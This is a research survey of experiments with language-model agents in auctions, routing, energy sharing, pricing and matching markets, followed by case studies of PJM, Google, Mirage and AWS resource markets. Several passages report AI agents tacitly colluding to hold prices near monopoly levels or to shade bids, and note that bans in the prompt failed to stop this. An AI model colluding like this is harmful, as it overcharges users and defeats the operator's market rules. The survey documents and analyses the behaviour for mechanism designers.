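Yao and colleagues use the 3/4 bound to motivate the Kelly experiment. But that bound, which Caragiannis and colleagues restate, applies to the value of the allocation before subtracting payments, so lower bids recover the lost value only if they also move shares towards the agents that value the resource most.

Agents that keep their bids low do less harm if one company owns both the agents and the cluster, because the payments stay inside the company. If outside users' bids pay for the machines, colluding agents could leave the owner unable to maintain them, even while the current machines are fully used.

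### Routes and servers

The form in which agents receive information can matter as much as its content. In *The Effect of State Representation on LLM Agent Behavior*, Goodyear, Guo and Johari (2025) had 18 GPT-4o agents choose routes through a simulated road network for 40 rounds. They varied whether the prompt gave past rounds as a full transcript or a summary, showed everyone's choices or only the agent's own, and reported payoffs or regrets. An agent's regret is how much higher its payoff would have been on the best available route.

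In the first network, two equally good routes become slower as more agents use them, and nine agents take each route in equilibrium. With full transcripts, the agents crowded onto one route and often switched, leaving about 15 percent of the group on the less busy one. With summaries, about 40 percent were on the less busy route.

The second network adds a free bridge between the two routes. Crossing it is always at least as good for the individual agent as not crossing, so all 18 agents cross in equilibrium. The table shows the average number that actually crossed.

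| History in the prompt | Payoffs, everyone's choices | Payoffs, own choices | Regrets, everyone's choices | Regrets, own choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 4.7 | 8.3 | 9.9 | 17.5 |
| Summary | 10.9 | 15.9 | 17.4 | 17.7 |

In an earlier laboratory experiment with the same network, an average of 14.8 out of 18 people took the bridge. When given a summary of its own regrets, GPT-4o came closer to equilibrium than people or two standard no-regret learning algorithms did.

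The routing agents played better with less information about the others, whereas the agents of Yao and colleagues needed more. But the tasks differed: the routing agents only had to find their own best route, and regret directly measures how much an agent could have gained by choosing differently. In a mechanism with private costs, the operator cannot calculate regrets, but an agent's own software could do so from the published messages and the agent's cost function.

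In equilibrium, all 18 agents take the bridge, and each has a travel cost of 360. A planner would send only two to four agents over it, for an average cost of about 298. Better prompts can bring agents closer to equilibrium, but whether that equilibrium is good for the group depends only on the rules of the game.

Newer models still crowd onto the same resource. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, gave 16 agents one job each and two servers, one that could process six jobs per round and one that could process two. In one test, GPT-6 Luna agents saw how many requests each server had received in the previous round. All 16 first chose the larger server. The ten it rejected then all moved to the smaller one, and the eight with unfinished jobs after that all moved back. This happened in each of 12 groups.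 When the researchers hid the request counts, the agents finished their jobs sooner.

In another test, the larger server had failed and then recovered, but the status report still listed it as unavailable. Nine jobs and one round remained. After the agents saw a record of one successful request, all nine Claude Haiku 5.5 agents chose the recovered server in all 24 groups that knew a recovery would last. That server processed six of the jobs, and the other server received none. This is not a Nash equilibrium, because each agent had a two-thirds chance of success but would have been certain to succeed if it alone had switched. All five models that Ezaki and colleagues tested, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, left some capacity unused after seeing such a record.

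Giving the agents different prompts was the remedy that worked. Ezaki and colleagues added an unexplained number to each prompt. With GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, groups whose members had different numbers spread their requests more evenly and completed more jobs than groups whose members had the same number. A price alone might not have had this effect, because at the price where demand equals capacity, identical agents are indifferent between the servers and could still all choose the same one.

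Small changes in format also had large effects. In a test of whether agents would try the recovered server without evidence of success, 1 percent of Haiku agents tried it after reading a compact status report, and 99 percent did after reading a longer report that listed the same capacities.

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) studied a simpler choice with older models. In each round, three or four agents each decided whether to request one unit of a resource, and the system overloaded if requests exceeded capacity. Overloads occurred in 53.8 percent of rounds with smaller models and 72.5 percent with larger ones, although the two groups of runs also differed in other ways. If each agent had requested at random with a probability equal to capacity divided by the number of agents, the rate would have been 26 percent with three agents and one unit, or 31 percent with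 four agents and two units.

That random rule is a demanding comparison because the payoffs gave agents a reason to request more often than it did. In the symmetric equilibrium, where requesting and waiting have the same average payoff, overloads would occur in 50 percent of rounds in the first case and about 57 percent in the second. The smaller models therefore performed close to what self-interested play predicts, while the larger models did worse. Much of the overload came from the payoff rule.

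### Batteries, grid access and shared reserves

*Behavioral Generative Agents for Power Dispatch and Auction* (Li, Kim and Chen, 2026) tested how language models manage electricity. In the first experiment, GPT-5 mini managed a home battery for 20 days, with a blackout on day 10, while the price varied randomly between 5 and 10 dollars per kilowatt-hour. Any energy left at the end was worthless, so the most profitable policy was to finish with an empty battery. When the prompt included examples of how another model had responded to a blackout, agents with two of the three assigned personalities kept more energy in reserve until the end. A supplier like this would not have the fixed cost function that the theorems require, because examples in its prompt change the price it would accept for its stored energy.

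In the second experiment, two data-centre companies competed for grid access at two sites. The first company valued the sites at $4 million and $6 million, and the second valued them at $8 million and $4 million. Prices rose over several rounds. A non-strategic bidder would bid the minimum required for each site as long as the site was worth the price to it. Li and colleagues ran the auction 30 times with each of three prompts for the model gpt-oss-120b.

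| Prompt | Average bidding behaviour |
|---|---|
| Maximise profit in the next round | Close to minimum bids |
| Maximise final profit | Higher bids in early rounds |
| Auction rules only | The highest bids, sometimes rising after the rival had withdrawn |

The rules-only prompt listed the agent's valuations but did not include an instruction to maximise profit, and the agents' notes show that they focused on securing the sites. The next-round prompt explained how to compare combinations of sites and when the current price was a sufficient bid. As in the Kelly experiment, the agents that matched the theory had received much of the strategy in their instructions. Good instructions don't guarantee a good market, however. *Large Language Models as Strategic Bidding Agents in P2P Energy Trading Markets* (2026) studies households that trade electricity with one another. Sellers pushed prices above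 the Nash equilibrium when language models did all the bidding.

When models share a resource that regrows, they have the opposite problem and tend to use too much. Restraint in this setting preserves the resource for everyone instead of reducing an owner's revenue. In *Draining the Energy Commons*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) had four copies of GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite or Grok-4.3 share an energy reserve for 24 rounds. The prompt told each agent to maintain its own electricity supply and warned that heavy use could reduce the group's future capacity. The agents could not communicate and did not pay for what they took.

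All three models preserved the reserve when it could regrow as fast as the agents needed energy. When the agents needed energy 20 percent faster than the reserve could regrow, it became effectively empty in 29 of 30 runs. The agents could have avoided this by using less or contributing some of their daytime surplus, and a simulated planner did keep the reserve healthy.

Self-interest alone does not explain the failure. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues also calculated an approximate equilibrium among agents that each cared only about their own supply. These agents preserved the reserve if they valued the next round at 95 percent of the current one. The language models behaved more like agents that valued it at 90 to 92 percent, though poor planning or a failure to coordinate could have the same result. More reasoning effort helped Gemini, whose reserve averaged 10 percent below its healthiest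 level instead of 46 percent, but did not help GPT or Grok. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes a similar finding from GovSim, an earlier simulation of fisheries, pastures and pollution. Few models sustained the resource, mostly because they failed to reason about the long-term effects of using it.

A mechanism like those in the earlier sections would not solve this problem on its own, because it sets payments for one round at a time. The price would also have to include the value of leaving energy in the reserve for later rounds.

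### Tests of designed mechanisms

As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have tested language models in a full Nash-implementation mechanism, such as the supplier mechanism of Rasouli and Teneketzis or the contractive mechanisms of Healy and Mathevet. The Kelly game is the closest case, but its equilibrium is not generally the planner's optimum.

Researchers have tested other kinds of designed rules. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) put agents in a sealed-bid VCG auction, where bidding truthfully is a dominant strategy, and found that whether they did so depended on the model. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) studied rules that pair five proposing agents with five accepting ones, without payments. Outcomes came closer to what the designer intended when the rules made honesty the best strategy, but complicated descriptions of the rules may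 have exceeded the models' reasoning ability. *CoopEval* (2026) includes contracts under which players share their gains with those who cooperate. The agents proposed the contracts themselves and voted on them, so the experiment tested how well they designed incentives as well as how they responded to them.

The VCG and matching results do not transfer directly to the supplier mechanism, because there an agent's best price and quantity depend on the other agents' messages, so it has to keep adjusting. A useful first test would give language models private cost functions and tell them to maximise profit, without suggesting a strategy, and would start some groups near the zero equilibrium. It would also have to measure total value minus cost, because a cartel would look like a success if researchers counted only the agents' profits.

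## Language-model agents in auctions and trading markets

Researchers have tested language models in several markets used or studied for decades. Some work well only if participants adjust to one another until they reach an equilibrium, as in the supplier mechanism. Others, such as VCG auctions, give each participant an action that is best whatever the others do.

### The double auction

In a double auction, buyers post bids, sellers post asking prices, and a trade takes place whenever a bid is at least as high as an asking price. Most large stock exchanges work this way. In 1962 the economist Vernon Smith published experiments in which people traded by these rules, each knowing only their own value or cost. Prices soon approached the level at which supply equals demand. Trades at that price give the planner's optimum without anyone having calculated it.

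Struski, Swistak and colleagues (2026), in *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs*, repeated Smith's basic experiment with language models. Each market had 11 buyers and 11 sellers. The buyers' values ran from $0.75 to $3.25 in steps of 25 cents, as did the sellers' costs, so supply equals demand at a price of $2, with six trades. Matching the highest-value buyer with the lowest-cost seller, and so on down the list, gives gains of $2.50, $2.00, $1.50, $1.00, $0.50 and $0, for a maximum total of $7.50.

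Struski and colleagues prompted agents to maximise their profit, and each agent could trade one unit per round. A program repeatedly picked a random agent that had not yet traded, up to 300 times a round. That agent could accept the best offer from the other side of the market or improve on the best offer from its own side. They ran the five-round experiment ten times for each model.

| Fifth round | Share of the $7.50 realised | Trades | Average price | Price dispersion around $2 |
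|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 91% | 6.2 | $2.13 | 11.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 4.1 | $2.24 | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67% | 3.5 | $1.82 | 15.6% |
| People (Smith) | Not given | 6 | $2.03 | 3.5% |

Among Smith's participants, dispersion fell from 11.8 percent in the first round to 3.5 percent in the fifth. Only GPT-5.4 mini showed a similar decline, from 27.6 to 11.7 percent.

Most improvements to the best bid or ask were one cent. If the best bid is $1 and the best ask is $3, they meet only after 200 such steps, and a round has only 300 turns for all its trades. GPT-5.4 agents usually waited until the gap had almost closed, risking their whole profit on a trade for one more cent, and rounds ended before many profitable trades could happen. Longer rounds might have allowed more trades, but Struski and colleagues point out that a slow market wastes gains from trade until it converges.

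The Gemini agents made too few trades, and some of those trades probably involved the wrong agents. If the highest-value buyers and lowest-cost sellers had made Gemini's 4.1 trades, they could have realised up to 94 percent of the gains instead of 72. For example, a seller with a cost of $2.50 that sells for $2.60 takes a buyer away from a seller with a lower cost. Gemini agents accepted offers while the gap between bid and ask still averaged about 50 cents, which makes such trades more likely.

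The smallest model, GPT-5.4 mini, may have done best because its buyers bargained less hard than its sellers, though the experiment was not designed to explain the result. Over 90 percent of its sellers' improvements were of one cent, while nearly 40 percent of its buyers' improvements were of more than 25 cents. The buyers' larger steps closed the gap in time for most trades to happen, but also kept the average price above $2. Both GPT models date from March 2026, and later models may trade differently.

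### Prices above the competitive level

Sellers that compete on price can also keep prices above the competitive level. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for similar products over 300 rounds. Each unit cost $1 to supply. The Nash equilibrium price was $1.47, and a monopolist that owned both firms would have charged $1.92. The agents saw past prices and their own sales and profits, but they could not communicate. The researchers prompted them to maximise long-run profit, without mentioning collusion.

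Prices quickly rose above the equilibrium, and small changes in the prompt affected how far they rose. When the prompt repeated that profit was the goal, total profits came close to the monopoly level. When it encouraged bold experiments and included the point that lower prices increase the number of units sold, the average price was $1.69. Adding an instruction to prefer earlier profits to later ones barely changed that average, although in theory collusion should be harder for impatient sellers to sustain.

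Fish and colleagues also tested whether the agents kept prices high to avoid a price war. They returned to earlier points in the runs, erased the agents' notes and replaced the agents' written plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. Prices rose by about 5 percent of the monopolist's markup. A sentence about undercutting the rival lowered prices by about the same amount. Avoiding a price war therefore seems to be one reason the agents set high prices, but the effect was small.

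In February 2026 they repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting. The average price was $1.79, and profits were 43 percent of the way from the equilibrium level to the monopoly level.

The GPT-4 agents also bid below the equilibrium level in repeated first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid. The two bidders valued the item equally, so in equilibrium both would bid its full value and earn nothing. Each earned an average of 11.5 percent of the item's value when told that lower bids mean lower payments, compared with 0.6 percent when told that higher bids win more often. These agents bid below the item's value without the detailed cooperative strategy that Yao and colleagues gave their agents in the Kelly game.

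*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) extended the pricing experiment to four sellers and four newer, inexpensive models, with reasoning at its lowest setting. With four sellers, the equilibrium price is $1.33 and the monopoly price is $2.05. Lee ran each combination 20 times, with 200 rounds per run. The table gives profits on a scale where 0 percent is the equilibrium level and 100 percent is the monopoly level.

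| Sellers | Average price | Profit | Runs in which prices settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude Haiku 4.5 | $1.91 | 79% | 19 |
| Four Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | $2.29 | 72% | 19 |
| Four DeepSeek Flash | $1.51 | 24% | 14 |
| Four GPT-5 nano | $2.62 | −15% | 0 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | $2.08 | 92% | 20 |
| One of each | $1.41 | 2% | 5 |

Mixing models did not reliably prevent collusion. Markets with one seller of each model had profits close to the equilibrium level, but a mixture of Gemini and Claude had the highest profits of any market. In mixed markets, Gemini tended to keep prices up but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which priced slightly below it. The supplier mechanism's price-gap penalty would make raising prices ahead of other sellers even less profitable.

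Lee also describes a 2026 experiment led by Bracale Syrnikov, in which pairs of agents built on GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose quantities. Outside enforcement reduced collusion, but prohibiting it in the prompt did not. An operator that wants to prevent collusion should therefore not rely on instructions alone.

### Collusion or failure to converge

High prices do not prove collusion. Struski and colleagues warn that inferring collusion from them assumes that agents would otherwise reach the competitive price. In their double auction, the average price in the last round was above the competitive price with two models and below it with the third. Repeated one-cent undercutting, which researchers have also treated as a sign of collusion, was common in that auction too.

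In Lee's results, GPT-5 nano's prices were the highest, but they drove away so many customers that the sellers earned less than they would have at the equilibrium. Every Gemini agent opened at $3.00 and every Claude agent at $2.50, both above the monopoly price. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds before mostly levelling off. After that, when a rival newly undercut them, Gemini and Claude agents lowered their own price in the next round only about a fifth of the time. Prices may therefore have stayed high partly because the agents stopped adjusting too soon, as Abada and Lambin suggested for reinforcement learners.

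Users pay too much both when agents fail to converge and when they collude by punishing price cuts. More rounds or better bidding software might fix a failure to converge, but better software could also help colluding agents collude more effectively. An operator could test for punishment by lowering one agent's price and watching how the others respond.

### Truthful bids

In a second-price auction, the winner pays the second-highest bid, so a bidder always does best to bid its true value. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) tested whether four older models do this. Three bidders each had a random value between $0 and $49. On average, Claude 3.5 Haiku bid $0.50 below its value, Gemini 2.0 Flash $1.60, GPT-4o $3.30 and Gemma 3 27B $5.30. The most common plan was to bid slightly below value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only if winners pay their own bids.

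The models did better in an ascending clock auction, which has the same best strategy. The price rises in steps, and at each one a bidder decides only whether to stay or leave. The average shortfall in this auction was between $0.10 and $1.20. Economists call such an auction obviously strategy-proof, because the worst result of following the best strategy is at least as good as the best result of departing from it. A bidder that leaves while the price is below its value earns nothing, and one that stays until the price reaches its value earns nothing at worst, so it does not have to think about the other bidders.

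Explanations helped in the sealed-bid version too. A prompt that described what happens after a win and after a loss, and stated that the bid does not set the price, cut the average error from $3.20 to $1.29. A shorter statement of the same point cut it to $1.95. Both reductions were no longer statistically significant at the 5 percent level after Zhu and colleagues corrected for the twenty prompts they tried. Prompts that asked agents to think about their opponents' actions raised the error from $3.16 to $3.93. Thinking about opponents can only distract a bidder whose best action does not depend on what they do, but an agent in the supplier mechanism has to take the others into account.

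An auction can be efficient even when bids are not truthful. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* reports VCG auctions in which Llama 3.1 8B made a truthful winning bid in only 1 of 30 trials, while Llama 4 Scout did so in all 30. Both models reached the efficient outcome every time. A small bidding error changes the winner only when another bidder has a similar value.

*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) compares second-price auctions with first-price auctions. In a first-price auction, each bidder should bid below its value by an amount that depends on the others' strategies. With three bidders and evenly distributed values, the equilibrium bid is two-thirds of a bidder's value. The table shows the average error as a percentage of the average correct bid. The researchers reconstructed the human figures from published summaries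 of earlier experiments.

| Bidder | Second-price | First-price |
|---|---|---|
| People | 5.6% | 24.8% |
| GPT-4o | 8.7% | 27.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.7% | 24.1% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.0% | 27.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 54.9% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.2% | 0.1% |

GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini came much closer to the theory when their best action did not depend on what the others did. This does not show that they understood the second-price rule, because an agent that always bids 90 percent of its value would produce the same pattern. Its bids would be 10 percent too low in a second-price auction and 35 percent too high in a first-price auction. GPT-4o's errors fit this habit, since it mostly underbid in the second-price auction and overbid in the first-price one.

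GPT-5 mini, which reasons at length before it answers, bid almost perfectly in both. It failed at the ascending clock auction because it stated the best strategy at the start but never completed the step-by-step procedure, so it recorded no bids. Zhu and colleagues likewise found that more capable models bid close to their true values in sealed-bid auctions. Simpler rules may therefore matter less for such models, at least in auctions that textbooks explain.

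### Matching without payments

Matching markets, which assign students to schools or workers to jobs, also differ in whether honesty is the best strategy. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* compares five matching rules with free negotiation, using GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Five agents sought places with five others, and all ten knew each other's preferences, which makes profitable lies easier to find. The researchers combined five sets of preferences with three settings (jobs, high schools and nurseries) and ran each combination 100 times per model and market.

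The best-known rule is deferred acceptance. Applicants submit rankings, and a program applies on their behalf to one school after another. Each school provisionally holds the applicant it ranks highest and rejects the rest. Applicants can't do better than by ranking schools honestly. If they all do, the result is stable, meaning that no applicant and school would both prefer each other to their assigned matches.

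In every test of deferred acceptance, at least 86 percent of results were stable. When a program paired agents at random for negotiations, at most 60 percent were. Agents did better when they could choose whom to approach, but still worse than deferred acceptance in most tests.

Another rule, random serial dictatorship, lets applicants choose in random order. At least 99 percent of its results were efficient for the applicants, compared with at most 46 percent under random pairing. A result is efficient for the applicants if none of them could do better without another doing worse.

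| Rule | Is honesty always best for applicants? | Honest rankings by the models | Honest rankings by people in earlier experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random serial dictatorship | Yes | 99–100% | 40–60% |
| Deferred acceptance | Yes | 95% | About 55% |
| Efficiency-adjusted deferred acceptance | No | 87% | About 70% |
| Top trading cycles | Yes | Mostly 70–90% for Gemini | 56–96% |
| Boston | No | Lowest of the five | Many misreported |

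The figures for the two versions of deferred acceptance come from tests whose preferences and instructions matched those of an earlier experiment with people, but the other comparisons are less closely matched.

Under the Boston rule, schools accept applicants permanently in each round. An applicant who loses at a popular first choice may then find its second choice full, so it can benefit from ranking a safer school first. The models often did this, and those that misreported often got a place they preferred to the one they would have had if everyone had been honest. Some misreports also help under the efficiency-adjusted rule, but they are harder to find, and misreporting often left the models worse off.

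Top trading cycles, in which applicants in effect trade their priorities at different schools, is an exception to the general pattern. Ranking schools honestly is always an applicant's best strategy under this rule, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini did so less often than under deferred acceptance. In some of the job-market tests, fewer than half of the results were efficient. The rule's complexity may have been the cause, or the models may have been looking for advantages that did not exist. GPT-5.2 was also less honest under several rules when the prompt described a job market instead of schools, although the rules were the same.

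In their written reasoning, the agents sometimes named the rule and its best strategy, even though neither was in the prompt. They had probably learned about these rules in training. Less has been published about the supplier mechanism, so an agent using it might need more explanation.

### Rules that agents can work out

These experiments suggest that language models do best when they can work out their best action from the information they already have. Honesty was the best strategy under top trading cycles, but the models did not always identify it. In the first-price auction, the best bid depended on the other bidders, but GPT-5 mini bid almost exactly the right amount because it could calculate the equilibrium from the rules and the distribution of values.

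Agents can't make such a calculation in the double auction, because each knows only its own value or cost and has to learn from the others' offers. Agents in the supplier mechanism face the same difficulty, so models that bid perfectly in a textbook auction might still fail there. But the supplier mechanism has agents submit complete proposals in every round, so one-cent steps could not use up all the trading time.

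The operator could supply a calculator that takes an agent's costs and the others' latest messages and returns the agent's best response. The language model would still have to estimate its costs but would not need to work out the strategy. To avoid the overshooting seen in the computing pool, the calculator would have to recommend smaller steps. Agents would still need a reason to take them.

An operator could instead choose VCG and accept its higher payments and longer messages. An honest report would then be best for each agent acting alone, but agents could still collude. In a second-price auction, for example, the two highest bidders can lower the price if one of them agrees to bid less.

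## Markets in use for computing and electricity

Operators that sell electricity or computing time mostly use simpler rules than VCG or the supplier mechanism. Electricity pools collect offers from generators and supervise them closely. Operators of computing markets have tried several kinds of auction, and many have since returned to posted prices or central scheduling.

### Offers and mark-ups in electricity pools

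Most American electricity pools are supply-function auctions, in which each generator submits a curve of prices and quantities. Rasouli and Teneketzis distinguish uniform-price pools, which pay all selected generators the market-clearing price, from discriminatory pools, which pay each one the price it offered.

Neither rule makes honesty the best strategy. In a discriminatory pool, a generator that offers at cost makes no profit, so it tries to guess the highest offer the operator will accept. In a uniform-price pool, a large generator can raise the price for all its output by overstating its costs. The false cost function that raised B's profit by 9 percent in the computing pool would work here too, and B would need only one inflated offer instead of many rounds of adjustment. Rasouli and Teneketzis criticise models of these pools that assume generators submit truthful curves, because they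 consider that assumption inconsistent with strategic behaviour.

PJM runs the wholesale electricity market for 13 American states and the District of Columbia. Its independent monitor splits the price into components. One is the mark-up, the difference between a generator's market offer and its cost-based offer. The figures below come from Monitoring Analytics' *2025 Annual State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026).

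| Component of the 2025 real-time price | Dollars per megawatt-hour | Share of price |
|---|---|---|
| Offers above cost | 3.56 | 7.0% |
| Offers below cost | −3.72 | −7.3% |
| Ten percent adder | 3.12 | 6.1% |
| Variable maintenance | 3.40 | 6.7% |
| Fuel and everything else | 44.37 | 87.5% |
| Average price | 50.73 | 100% |

The positive and negative mark-ups almost cancel. But PJM lets generators add 10 percent to their cost-based offers, so a generator that leaves this adder out of its market offer appears to sell below cost. If the adder does not reflect a real cost, the net mark-up is about 2.96 dollars, or 6 percent of the price. The monitor's total for components related to market power is 6.35 dollars, or 12.5 percent, which matches the sum of the mark-ups, the adder and variable maintenance.

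These figures do not measure how far PJM is from the planner's optimum, because a mark-up wastes resources only if it changes which generators run or how much users buy. In the computing pool's quantity game, for example, the price was 23 percent too high but total surplus fell by only 4 percent. The figures also do not separate offers calculated by software from offers written by people, so they cannot confirm or rule out the algorithmic collusion that researchers have found in simulations.

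Monitoring Analytics rated generators' behaviour in the energy market as competitive but the structure of local markets as not competitive. When power lines fill up, only a few generators may be able to serve an area. PJM tests for this. The monitor recommends holding every generator that fails the test to its cost-based offer, but PJM had not adopted this by April 2026. The monitor also found that PJM's capacity auctions, which pay generators to be available in future years, were not competitive, according to MyChesCo's *PJM Market Report Finds Energy Markets Competitive, Capacity Markets Not*.

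The monitor argues that competitive outcomes require effective rules against market power. Such rules depend on someone who can check costs, whereas Nash implementation is meant for an operator that cannot. A regulator can compare a gas plant's offer with the price of gas, but would find it much harder to check an AI agent's claim about what delaying a job costs its owner.

PJM also makes separate payments, called uplift, to generators whose market revenue does not cover their costs of running when the operator needs them. Start-up costs caused the same problem in the computing pool. Uplift came to $765 million in 2025, about 1 percent of PJM's total billing. Two units at one power station received 22 percent of it.

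### Google's internal auctions

Around 2009, Google tested a market for computing resources among its engineering teams. *Using a Market Economy to Provision Compute Resources Across Planet-wide Clusters* (Stokely, Winget and colleagues, 2025) describes six experimental auctions. Teams used budget dollars from Google to buy and sell long-term rights to processors, memory and disk space in particular clusters.

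Each team listed the bundles it would accept and the most it would pay for any one of them. Software then ran a clock auction. At each set of prices, it requested the cheapest acceptable bundle for every team whose limit covered its price, then raised the price of any resource for which requests exceeded supply, until no shortages remained. With about 100 bidders and 100 resources, this took a few minutes. The designers rejected VCG because it would have been too hard to compute and would not have given everyone the same price per unit.

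The clock auction finds prices at which no resource is oversubscribed, but it does not maximise total value. Teams received a whole bundle or nothing, so some resources could go unsold even when teams wanted them. The auction might also never end if some participants bought and sold at the same time, although Stokely and colleagues considered this unlikely in practice.

Google set higher starting prices in crowded clusters, and most bids were for resources in less crowded ones. Some large teams sold their rights in expensive clusters and moved. Others paid much more to stay, because moving would have required them to re-engineer their software. Google would otherwise have had to decide which teams should move without knowing what moving would cost each one.

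The auctions revealed less about how much teams valued the resources. Over the last three auctions, the median gap between a winner's limit and the price it paid fell from 0.9 to 0.25 and then to 0.09 percent. If teams had bid their true values, many winners should have had limits well above the price. Teams had probably learned to bid close to the provisional prices displayed during bidding. Stokely and colleagues also saw teams profit from price differences between auctions, which led Google to redesign its budgeting to discourage hoarding. Google could observe that teams moved to emptier clusters, but not how close the result was to the planner's optimum.

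### How users gamed Mirage

Mirage was an auction for time on 148 wireless sensors at an Intel laboratory in Berkeley. It began in December 2004, and bidding was the only way to get access. Users paid in credits. Every hour, the system ranked bids by credits per sensor-hour and accepted them in that order wherever they still fitted into the schedule.

*Addressing Strategic Behavior in a Deployed Microeconomic Resource Allocator* (Ng, Buonadonna and colleagues, 2005) analyses the system's first four months, when 11 research projects used it. Bids per sensor-hour varied by a factor of more than 10,000, and prices rose steeply before conference deadlines. An auction could therefore do much better than a queue, provided the bids reflected real differences in value.

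Users soon took advantage of the rules. At first they could see one another's bids, and some bid one or two credits when nobody else was bidding. Competitors bid once and perhaps revised their bid once, instead of raising their bids until the user with the highest value won, as they would have in theory. An auction could therefore close before the bids reflected users' values.

Users did more damage by exploiting the 72-hour booking window. When the window was full, new time became available one hour at a time, so a request for 16 hours could be met before a request for 32, however much the user who wanted 32 hours offered. Users asked for shorter and shorter blocks until the winning bids were for two hours, which was too short for some experiments.

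On March 29, 2005, the operators hid current bids and changed the window so that long and short requests could compete. Four days later, a user exploited a remaining weakness. After a rival bid 1,590 credits for all 97 sensors of one type for 32 hours, the user split a request for the same sensors into three bids, each for four hours.

| Bid | Sensors | Hours | Credits | Credits per sensor-hour |
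|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival | 97 | 32 | 1,590 | 0.51 |
| User, first part | 40 | 4 | 130 | 0.81 |
| User, second part | 24 | 4 | 5 | 0.05 |
| User, third part | 33 | 4 | 1 | 0.01 |

The expensive bid won 40 sensors, so no request for all 97 could succeed. The two cheap bids then won the rest. The user paid 136 credits in total, or 0.35 per sensor-hour, and beat a rival offering 0.51. (Ng and colleagues print the rival's figure as 0.0512, which is ten times too small.) A single bid of 136 credits for all 97 sensors would have ranked below the rival's.

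Ng and colleagues knew from the start that their auction did not make honesty the best strategy. They considered a version of VCG, but it was too hard to compute exactly, and approximate versions lose the incentive to be honest. The supplier mechanism is much easier to compute, but it does not handle requests for a fixed bundle of sensors.

### Credits, budgets and simpler rules

The same research group built Bellagio, an auction for extra processor time on PlanetLab, a worldwide network of research computers. Bellagio received only 23 bids before the group shut it down in the summer of 2005. PlanetLab already gave every user an equal share of each machine for free, and Bellagio could at most triple a user's share of processor time. AuYoung, Buonadonna and colleagues (2008), in *Two Auction-Based Resource Allocation Environments*, also report that memory or disk speed limited many experiments,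 so extra processor time was of little use. They attribute Bellagio's failure to the free alternative and don't regard it as evidence against markets.

The auctions also made users wait. About 10 percent of Mirage's bids were for jobs that could not wait an hour for the next auction. *Practical Market-Based Resource Allocation*, a 2007 report on both systems, found that some users would not or could not accept the uncertainty of an auction. It proposed a "buy-it-now" option that would provide resources immediately at a higher price.

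Credits caused further problems because users could not spend them elsewhere. If credits are plentiful, everyone bids as much as the rules allow, and if they are scarce, heavy users run out. Mirage returned the credits it collected to all users in fixed proportions. It also taxed savings above a baseline at 5 percent every four hours, so a user who stopped bidding would lose half of any excess in just over two days. These rules helped users who had run out of credits, but they also made a credit's value depend on when its owner next needed the sensors, whereas the proofs use quasi-linear payoffs, which require money to have a constant value.

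Shneidman, Ng and colleagues, in *Why Markets Could (But Don't Currently) Solve Resource Allocation Problems in Systems*, suggested using real money, though they expected researchers to object to losing resources to richer groups. They also noted that users often do not know how much computing a job needs or what it is worth to them, and may prefer a simpler system even if it allocates resources less well.

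*Tycoon* describes a prototype that divides resources in proportion to what users pay, so they don't have to wait for an auction to close or place each bid by hand. Strategic bidding can reduce its efficiency, as it does in the Kelly mechanism, which divides resources in much the same way.

Companies can also share machines without prices, by contributing to a common pool and drawing on it under a fixed rule. Weber (2010), in *Mechanism Design in Shared Infrastructures*, works out an example with two identical companies that each need the machines 80 percent of the time. When only one needs them, it can use the whole pool.

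| Rule when both need the machines | Contribution per company | Net benefit per company |
|---|---|---|
| No pool, each uses its own | 0.894 | 6.211 |
| Equal shares | 0.600 | 6.200 |
| Shares in proportion to contributions | 0.825 | 6.302 |
| Planner's optimum | 0.849 | 6.303 |

When the two companies share the pool equally, each contributes so little that both would be better off without it. Sharing in proportion to contributions almost reaches the optimum. This is a theoretical calculation for two identical companies, but it suggests that a simple sharing rule can sometimes achieve most of what a more elaborate mechanism would.

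### Cloud spot prices

Amazon Web Services (AWS) ran a much larger auction for spare computing capacity from 2009 to 2017. Customers submitted secret bids for each type of machine in each data-centre zone. AWS accepted the highest bids until it ran out of machines, and every winning bidder paid the lowest accepted bid. When the price rose above a customer's bid, AWS shut down that customer's machine.

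Suppose AWS has three machines and receives bids of 10, 6, 5 and 4 cents. The first three customers each pay 5 cents, the lowest winning bid. The third could lower its bid to just above 4 cents and still win, so bidding what the machine is worth to it is not its best strategy. The first has a reason to raise its bid, because it pays 5 cents whether it bids 10 cents or 10 dollars, and a higher bid protects it from being shut down later. MailChannels, an email company, described how customers could use very high bids to keep cheap machines running permanently. But if several customers do this when capacity is short, the price can rise far above what the machines are worth to them. AWS eventually capped bids.

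Customers also could not be sure that the price reflected competition. In *Analyzing AWS Spot Instance Pricing*, George, Wolski and colleagues describe a machine whose spot price stayed at about 22 dollars an hour for roughly six hours in January 2016, although its regular price was 1.19 dollars. They suspect that AWS had set a hidden minimum price to keep anyone from using the machine.

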